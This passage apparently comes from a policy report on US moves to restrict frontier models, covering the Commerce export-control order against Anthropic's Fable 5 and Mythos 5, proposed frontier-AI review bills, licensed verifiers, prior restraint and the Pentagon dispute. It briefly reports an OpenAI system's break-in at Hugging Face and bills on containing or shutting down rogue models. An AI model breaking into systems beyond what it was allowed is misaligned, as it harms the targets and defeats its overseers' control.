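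Commerce could reply that AI is different because of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself accuses Chinese developers of copying its models this way. If enough answers can recreate much of a model's ability, then giving someone access to the model starts to look like slowly transferring the technology.

The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is converted into object code for computers to run. A determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code. By the same logic, the risk of distillation should not make a chat with a model count as releasing the technology behind it. The analogy is imperfect, since copying a frontier model's abilities may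 be far more valuable than recovering one program's source code. But that difference is a reason to change the rule, and the existing text must still support the order.

Applied to some concrete cases, the rules probably work as follows.

| Case | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the weights to a data centre abroad | Yes |
| A Canadian engineer in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Probably, as a deemed export to Canada |
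| A user in Toronto receives a working attack tool from the model | Arguably, if export rules control that kind of tool |
| A user in Toronto receives help with a contract | Probably not |
| A French tourist in Chicago uses the model | Probably not, because the tourist receives no controlled technology or source code |

### The exclusion for published software

Anthropic might also have relied on section 734.7 of the export rules, which excludes published software and technology. According to the Harvard essay, this exclusion could plausibly have applied because Fable 5 was so widely available.

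The argument that Fable 5 was published software is harder to make than it looks, because the public could use the model but could not download it, and Anthropic kept the weights secret. It is also in tension with the company's argument that access is not an export, which depends on users having received a service and never the software. Lawyers can plead both in the alternative, but the argument about access seems much stronger. The exclusion for published software would not help Anthropic with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

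Open-weight models fit the exclusion far better because anyone can obtain a copy. Export controls are therefore easier to impose on hosted models, which a developer can already withdraw, than on published weights, which nobody can recall.

### How far the legal scholars disagree

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for it. The Harvard essay concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". But both accept that export law can cover model weights and doubt that it covers ordinary remote use.

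Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay differ mainly over how much the theory about dangerous outputs can justify. Rozenshtein was writing before Bloomberg published the letter and had to guess at its legal basis. The Harvard essay could check the theory against Lutnick's wording, which gave it little support. Based on what is now public, the order looks defensible as applied to foreign employees who handle the weights, if the government can show that it identified the technology properly, but weak as applied to the hundreds of millions of people who only typed questions.

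Other existing powers do not obviously fit better. Treasury sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services, but they rest on an emergency-powers law that exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's replies. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route within export law: BIS could add models with specified abilities to a temporary category on its public control list, so every developer would at least know where the threshold was. BIS would still need authority over remote access.

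### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would provide that authority. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. A Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), has two sponsors from each party. Mayer Brown described the legislation as still pending on 30 June.

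The House bill would extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access, which it defines as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. BillTrack50's *Remote Access Security Act* adds that the access must be at least negligent and must pose a serious risk to national security. Commerce could then regulate the programmer in Toronto directly, without arguing that a reply contains the model. But it would have to connect that kind of access to a serious risk, which might be difficult for a rule covering every foreigner.

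Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power, since Congress would have little need to grant authority that already existed. The bill is some evidence of this, but it is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt and courts tend to give little weight to bills that have not become law.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The first known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked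 the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion argues that the order exceeds the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit. According to the LessWrong commentary, Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but suing would end any chance of a settlement with an administration the company was already fighting over a Pentagon blacklisting.

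Getting a court to rule on the merits is difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Lutnick also withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, so the government can now argue that a court has nothing left to set aside. Legion can reply that a defendant should not be able to escape a ruling by stopping temporarily, especially if it has reserved the right to start again.

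There appears to have been no ruling on the order's legality, so Commerce can still threaten to use the same power. Kessler told the House committee that developers who stay out of the voluntary process now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

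## Designs for a statutory review: tests, licences and independent verifiers

Congress could end the argument over the Commerce Department's existing powers by legislating new ones. By early December 2026, members of both parties had proposed several laws that would have outsiders examine frontier models, and some of the proposals would let the government hold back a model's release. None has passed, and unpassed bills expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so the proposals matter mainly as designs for the next Congress.

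### From the 2023 licensing plan to the December bills

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent oversight body license companies building sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. OpenAI openly supported licensing at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the plan never became law. In 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill that would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer that deployed a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

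The current round began in June 2026 with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA). Private auditors licensed by CAISI would check frontier developers, and each violation would cost a developer $1 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

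On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. One of the four, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He was responding to an OpenAI system's break-in at Hugging Face.

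The Senate was working on its own framework when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to its leaders on 16 September. Their main requests were that the government set binding safety standards, that independent auditors examine models, and that states remain free to go further.

Members of Congress had put forward three proposals by 4 December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan had also revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE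 is therefore the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

### What the companies propose

OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would make testing before release mandatory but give the tester no power to block a model. A marked-up critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement will be effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under the blueprint, developers would remain liable for severe harm, with no blanket protection for those that complied. But the blueprint states this as a single principle, and a court would need a much more precise rule.

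The June proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is stricter, because it would make outside tests for four dangers binding, as in aircraft certification. Anthropic later circulated a much weaker draft bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. To stop a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

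Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because it lost its best model for 18 days over a letter. But a full court case may take too long if a model is already helping attackers. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | What the developer must do | Enforcement |
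|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Department of Energy | Take part in testing before release | At least $1 million a day |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Private verifiers licensed by CAISI | Undergo audits and report hazards | $1 million per violation |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July) | Private verifiers licensed by Commerce, for the largest developers | Publish a report by launch; no approval needed | Fines; emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
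| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | Private verifiers | Undergo evaluation; no binding federal safety standards | Federal power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft, December) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet safety standards set by the government | Commerce Secretary can block a release; emergency orders; liability |
| MONITOR Act (announced December) | Private verifiers | Get approval before release | No release without approval |
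| OpenAI's blueprint | Private assessors | Undergo testing before release | Liability for severe harm |
| Amodei's proposal (June) | Qualified outside testers | Take binding tests for four dangers | Binding results |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Evaluators that certify themselves | Undergo an outside evaluation | Court order at Commerce's request |
| Third Way's proposal (August) | Government | Pass vetting before release | Models that fail stay off the market |

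The entries for SAFE, MONITOR and Trahan's revision follow Hashim and colleagues' summary. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) confirms several points about SAFE, including the emergency power, civil penalties and freedom for states to go further. Beyer was still asking experts for comments in November, so the details may change.

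### Which models a law covers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bases developers' duties on computing power and company size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. Every developer of such a model must publish a report at launch and notify the Commerce Department of serious safety incidents within 72 hours. The other duties depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending over the past three years.

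| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main extra duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The spending test is better than California's revenue test at catching a well-funded start-up with few customers. Neither test measures what a model can do. If a developer finds a way to train a dangerous model with half the computing power, the bill would not cover that model. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could only raise the thresholds, so extending the law to a smaller but more dangerous model would take another act of Congress.

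A capability test like the one in Trump's executive order would catch that model, but someone has to test a model to know whether the law applies to it. A statute could use computing power to determine which developers must submit a model for a quick capability check, and use the result to determine whether a full review follows. It would also need to require developers of smaller models to report any listed danger that their own tests revealed.

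### Against what standard, and who has to prove it

Under the July FRONTIER Act, verifiers judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Act defines risk as acceptable when it has been mitigated enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. This gives a reviewer some basis for accepting a useful but risky model.

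But the standard could permit a lot of risk. Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster (these figures are invented). The expected harm is $20 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. The people who benefit may not be the people in danger. And because nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

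The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with making or releasing a cyber weapon, even when a person directs the attack. California's law mostly misses this danger. The bill covers such help only if it is "not publicly available". If other models can already produce the same attack code, as Anthropic found with Fable 5, a developer could argue that the help is public. The bill separately excludes information people can find elsewhere, but counts only sources other than foundation models. This suggests that Congress would not want a developer to be excused because another model offers the same help, but the main definition should make this explicit.

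The July version of the revised FRONTIER Act required the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. That brought it closer to binding federal safety standards than Hashim and colleagues suggest when they describe the revised Act as having none. But each developer still chose its own risk thresholds. If a verifier recommended a repair, the developer had to explain its response, but the bill itself did not generally require it to make the repair. The Under Secretary's rules could add that requirement.

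Licensing laws usually require the developer to show that a model is acceptable. The July FRONTIER Act instead requires the government to show that the model is dangerous, since the Commerce Secretary must support an emergency order with "adequate evidence" at a hearing. Anthropic's draft also puts the burden of proof on the government, and the judge would not have to defer to the government's view. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If tests cannot establish whether a model's safeguards will hold, the developer loses under a licensing law but wins under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft.

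### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed power to halt a model of these proposals. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover only particular users or purposes, so the Secretary would not have to shut down a whole service over one dangerous feature.

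The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary could act at once but would have to explain why in writing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | Last day to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the developer asked on day 10 |
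| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| Up to 135 | A final order issued on day 45 runs out, unless the Secretary renews it on new findings |

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Until the order was final, courts could hear only constitutional claims. A model could therefore be offline for 45 days, more than twice as long as the Fable 5 suspension, before a judge considered whether the Secretary had the facts right.

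In other respects the bill offers far more protection than Anthropic had in June. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and give the developer the evidence before a hearing. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones, so a six-week shutdown could end without any published explanation.

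Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could mean up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by making a small change.

The bill would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still be able to repeat the June export-control order by citing a different ground, the chance of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A court would then have to decide whether that concern was really about catastrophic risk. Congress could close this gap by covering any order that withdraws a model from general use, whatever the stated reason.

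Another House bill would give the Homeland Security secretary a role in shutting down rogue models, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office. If Congress passed both bills, it would have to reconcile that role with FRONTIER's rule that only one process applies.

### Private verifiers

An independent verification organisation is a government-licensed private auditor that checks a developer's safety claims and procedures. FRONTIER and MONITOR depend on these organisations, whereas SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies.

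Under the July FRONTIER Act, each very large developer hires a verifier and gives it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. It sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so officials don't have to rely on the company's version. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix, and the verifier then has 7 days to judge whether the plan is enough. A redacted report must be public within 30 days.

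None of these dates depends on a model's release, so a verifier could report in January and July while the developer released models in March and May. But the verifier must issue a new report within a week if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The main argument for private verifiers is that the science of testing is immature and has to develop quickly. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that giving CAISI more money wouldn't be enough because the necessary tests do not exist yet. The best independent work comes from small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed market would guarantee them access and attract investment. Private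 firms can also change their methods and pay high salaries more easily than a government office can.

Another attraction of private verifiers is that they do not work for the president. This matters because White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. But the FRONTIER Act would limit verifiers' distance from politics, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses them and can revoke their licences. An administration that wanted to punish or protect a company could put pressure on its verifier. Expert panels could advise on licences, but the bill does not make their advice binding.

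Critics worry more about the companies, because a developer that chooses and pays its verifier can replace one that causes too much trouble. The problem would be severe in this market. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five frontier laboratories, so a verifier that lost one customer would lose about a fifth of its possible business.

Evidence from another industry suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had auditors assigned to a random group of factories, paid from a central fund, and checked by other inspectors who repeated some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit,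 and the factories polluted less. Judging a frontier model is harder than measuring smoke, so an auditor who wanted to please an AI developer could more easily do so without lying.

The July FRONTIER Act adopts one of Gujarat's three remedies by letting the Under Secretary order another assessment to check a verifier's findings. It omits the other two, which are assigning verifiers at random and paying them from a common fund. It also leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. Anthropic's draft would do even less. Charlie Bullock, quoted by Hashim, expects that if evaluators can certify themselves, they will compete by offering "the least bothersome audits".

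The threat of losing a licence pushes verifiers in the other direction. Under the July bill, a verifier must lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. That gives it a strong reason to report every possible weakness. However, the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that was merely careless would have little to fear from victims' lawsuits. Some protection may be necessary to attract verifiers at all, because few firms could get insurance against a billion-dollar disaster.

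The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, because there are so few companies to examine, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private market. SAFE uses government assessment. Its evaluators would not depend on developers for income, but they would work for the administration in power, and Congress would have to fund far more of them than CAISI can afford. Industry objects to any deep access. NetChoice, a trade group, warned that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could expose trade secrets.

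Most of SAFE's measures would start 18 months after enactment, though emergency orders would be available almost immediately. FRONTIER's verifiers might not start much sooner, because the July text allows six months for writing the licensing rules, then gives developers a year after the first suitable verifier gets its licence. At 2026's typical interval of 49 days between frontier releases, a leading company would launch about 11 models in 18 months.

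### When the tester misses the deadline

A law that makes release depend on a test needs a rule for what happens when the tester is late. American law sometimes lets the applicant go ahead if officials don't respond in time. A drug company can start testing a new medicine on people 30 days after applying, unless the FDA objects. Companies planning a large merger also wait 30 days and can then complete it, unless officials ask for more information.

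Before 2016, a manufacturer could begin producing a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency took no action within 90 days. Congress then changed the law to require a positive decision from the agency first. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency typically finished fewer than 10% of these reviews on time between 2017 and 2022. An understaffed AI tester could easily build up a similar backlog, even if it found no dangerous models.

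If silence counts as permission, a developer could use up the review period by providing access late or answering questions slowly. The period should therefore start only when testers have everything they need, and pause if the developer withholds something.

The earlier example of a one-month review, which used invented figures including a 2% chance of danger, $100 billion of harm and a 70% detection rate, gives a rough idea of how long to wait. Suppose testers are halfway through and have found nothing. If both halves of the test catch equal numbers of dangerous models and raise equal numbers of false alarms, the chance that this model is dangerous is now about 1.4%. Finishing would prevent about $0.74 billion of expected harm. Two more weeks would cost $0.25 billion, and the risk of an alarm adds about $0.09 billion, so the test is worth finishing. But if the remaining work would take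 more than about 40 days, waiting would cost more than it saves.

On these numbers, an immediate launch and an indefinite wait are both mistakes. A law could instead give the tester one short extension if it explains in writing what remains to be done. After that, the developer could launch a hosted model while the government kept the power to halt it. Open weights need a stricter rule, because the government cannot recall them once they are released.

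The July FRONTIER Act largely avoids the question by not tying any government test to a release. When the Commerce Secretary is late, the developer usually benefits, since a provisional order lapses after 45 days whether or not the Secretary has held a hearing. But if a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, the Secretary has 14 days to answer, and the bill has no rule for a missed deadline. Hashim and colleagues give no deadline for approvals under MONITOR. If that bill has none, a slow regulator could keep a harmless model off the market without ever refusing it.

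### One unfinished test under each design

Suppose an American company has earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion on AI over the past three years. It has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations and plans to offer it through its own servers on Monday. By Friday, outside testers have confirmed that the model can take over a simulated company network. They have found no way past its safeguards so far, but need two more weeks to test them. Suppose also that each proposal is fully in force unless otherwise stated.

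**The July FRONTIER Act** would probably let the company launch on Monday. The company would have to publish its report by then, including the results of its completed risk assessments. If it has promised in its safety framework to finish testing first, launching would break the law and could cost it up to $1 million a day, about a twentieth of its average daily revenue. The Commerce Secretary could stop the launch only by determining that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and an unfinished test with no bad result is weak evidence of that. The June draft would probably lead to the same outcome, since the Act was developed from it.

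Trahan's revision would probably allow the launch too. The company would also have to follow any stricter state law, which the July version would have overridden.

Under MONITOR, the company would have to wait because it has no approval. Officials would not need to show that anything was wrong with the model. The verifier might finish in two weeks, but the company could not sell the model until the regulator had also decided.

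Under **SAFE**, the company would probably have to wait as well, because it could not yet show that the model met the government's standards. Government evaluators should have started earlier, since the draft requires tests before a company uses a model internally, so unfinished evaluations might be less common than under the other designs. During the first 18 months, however, the Secretary would have few powers besides emergency orders, so the company could probably launch on Monday.

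The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets tough penalties but does not make clear when a developer may release a model. It requires developers to take part in testing and supply what the government asks for, but it does not require them to pass. A company that had cooperated fully could argue that it was free to launch. Officials would reply that a requirement to test before release means the testing must be finished first.

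OpenAI's blueprint raises a similar question. If the law only requires the company to submit the model, the company can launch on Monday, but if the law requires a completed test, the company has to wait two weeks and can then launch whatever the result. A bad result would then matter mainly in court, where victims could use it to show that the company knew about the danger.

Anthropic's October draft would let the company release the model unless the Commerce Department won a court order. The department would have to explain over a weekend why the model was dangerous, using tests that had found no weakness in the safeguards. Amodei's June proposal would instead keep the model in the laboratory until testing is finished, if its binding tests work like aircraft certification. Third Way's plan would do the same, except that trusted defenders would get early access.

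If the testers found a universal jailbreak on the Wednesday after the planned launch, the model would still be unreleased under MONITOR, and the company could repair it before any customer depended on it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the model would already have been on sale for two days. A licensed verifier that considered the risk imminent would have until Saturday to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model immediately. By Saturday, attackers could have had access to it for most of a week.

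## Free speech, favouritism and the limits on a power to block release

Depending on the proposed law, a judge, a regulator or the Commerce Secretary could hold back a model. Two objections apply whoever has the power. Releasing a model may be a form of speech, which the US Constitution protects against restriction before publication, and officials could use the power to reward allies and punish critics.

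### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official act that stops expression before it takes place, rather than punishing it afterwards. English printers needed a licence until 1695, and American courts are deeply suspicious of anything similar. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome the "heavy presumption" against such restraints.

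A prosecutor has to persuade a jury that words already published broke the law, whereas a censor only has to predict harm. The public can't check that prediction because it hasn't seen the material. Censors also tend to be overcautious, because they are blamed for what they let through and rarely for what they block. A reviewer of AI models would be in much the same position.

The government can sometimes overcome the presumption against blocking publication. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. So a court may stop publication if it fears a great enough disaster, but the order achieves little once someone else publishes the information.

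*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) limits how a government may review material before release, even where such review is allowed. Ronald Freedman, who ran a Baltimore cinema, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because Maryland's procedure gave exhibitors too little protection. In the one reported Maryland appeal that showed how long the process took, the first court judgment came after four months and the film's final clearance after six. Under the ruling in *Freedman*, a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, and must prove to the court that the law does not protect the film. The court must then rule promptly.

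### The encryption cases

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same problems as the export controls on encryption software in the 1990s. It supported the best-known challenge to those controls, brought by Daniel Bernstein. Officials had told Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because programmers use source code to exchange ideas and the rules had neither firm deadlines nor proper court review.

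In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court also said that because code makes computers do things, the government could regulate it under a less demanding standard than it must meet for a pamphlet.

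These precedents are weaker than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The Bernstein court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never produced a ruling. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code. The Junger court sent its case back to the lower court without deciding whether the controls were lawful.

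### Weights, services and answers

A company that releases a model may be publishing weights, running a service or supplying answers, and the argument for protection differs for each.

Publishing **weights** looks most like publishing a program, except that training produces weights, and people can't write or read them as they do source code. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who also analysed the Fable 5 order, argued in a 2024 Lawfare essay that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute them. A researcher could reply that scientists do study weights, and that a file can carry information even if people need a machine to extract it, as with a music recording. A court might well protect a researcher who shares weights to support a published finding, but give much less protection to a company distributing a product. The government also has its best reason to act before release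 when the weights will be open.

Offering a hosted service is less like publishing, since customers never receive the program. The closest recent ruling concerns TikTok. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would shut the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though about 170 million Americans used it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but used the less demanding standard, because Congress's fear that China would obtain Americans' data was an adequate reason unrelated to what people posted. However, Congress passed that law after long debate, whereas Commerce withdrew Fable 5 by private letter.

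A model's answers look the most like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that users have a right to receive information from a model and to use it in their own speech, even though the model has no rights. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no person is communicating when a model writes something its developer never planned. Courts have not settled the matter. In May 2025, a federal judge let product claims against Character.AI proceed. She declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's answers as speech, but let the company invoke its users' right to receive them.

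### Function and message

Under the less demanding standard, called intermediate scrutiny, the government must show an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than that purpose requires. An appeals court used this standard in 2001 to uphold an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but found that the law was aimed at what the program did. The government could use the same reasoning to defend a rule against releasing a model that can break into computer networks.

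The reasoning works less well for biology. If a model explains how to make a pathogen more contagious, the danger comes from what the text tells the reader. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), about a ban on training and advising terrorist groups. It held that the ban regulated speech based on its content and applied a tougher standard, but still upheld the ban. A review for biological dangers may therefore be lawful, but the government would probably need better evidence than it would for a model that carries out cyberattacks itself.

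The June order against Fable 5 would probably have fared badly even under the easier standard. Its stated purpose concerned the model's function, but it cut off everyone's access because of a technique that also worked on other models. EFF objects that models with similar hacking abilities faced no such controls, which makes it hard to argue that the restriction was necessary. But EFF accepts that real cyber risks may eventually justify limited rules, provided they are rational and evenhanded.

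If a review really is about function, courts may not require all the safeguards in *Freedman*. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that Chicago did not need them to require permits for large events in its parks, because the permits did not depend on what people planned to say. Officials still needed adequate standards, and applicants needed effective access to a court. Lawmakers could include the *Freedman* safeguards anyway, in case a court decides that reviewing a model is more like licensing a film than issuing a park permit.

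### How officials could misuse the power

Officials could seriously damage a company just by delaying its release. Suppose two rivals submit equally capable models on the same day, under a law that allows 30 days for review. Officials clear one model in 3 days and the other in 30. Both reviews meet the deadline, but one company gets a 27-day head start, more than half of the typical 49 days between a leading developer's releases, and the other has no refusal to appeal.

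Control over early access creates a similar opportunity. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly approves the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting a competitor his family has invested in release its own. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but with the rules and the partner list secret, outsiders would have trouble finding out if one did.

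Officials could also demand changes to what a model says. The Center points to Trump's executive order against "woke AI", which covers models that federal agencies buy, and worries that officials could secretly impose similar demands as a condition of release. An open demand would probably fail in court because it would target the model's message, but a company that wanted its launch approved might accept a private one without suing. China's approval process already includes tests of political content, so it is plausible that a government would use release approval to control what models say.

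The Center does not rule out such a power for presidents. It accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and that Congress may need to authorise temporary restrictions. The R Street Institute is more worried about precedent. It warns that once one administration has used an export-control order this way, any later one can use it against a company it finds inconvenient.

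### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began before Fable 5 shows how courts handle claims that officials have misused a security power. It concerned government purchasing, so it is only a partial guide to how courts would treat a power over public release.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and it publicly refused the day before. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon had never before applied this label to an American company, according to the R Street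 Institute. It completed the paperwork within days under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, given it no chance to respond beforehand and gone beyond what the statute allowed. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, wrote after the public announcements. Michael warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on that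 claim. He also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the action.

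The courts disagreed partly because they were applying different statutes. The statute in the California case covers sabotage by "an adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from much the same events. The majority, excerpted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), reasoned that the Pentagon had included Anthropic in a $200 million contract award even though the company had argued for such limits since its founding, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin noted that the restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble, and that talk of a supply-chain risk began only after the argument became public.

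The Pentagon's security argument is serious because it can test the version of Claude it has but will soon need a newer one. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that AI "three months from now will be totally different", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. He nonetheless agreed with Lin, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), that invoking national security should not end judicial review.

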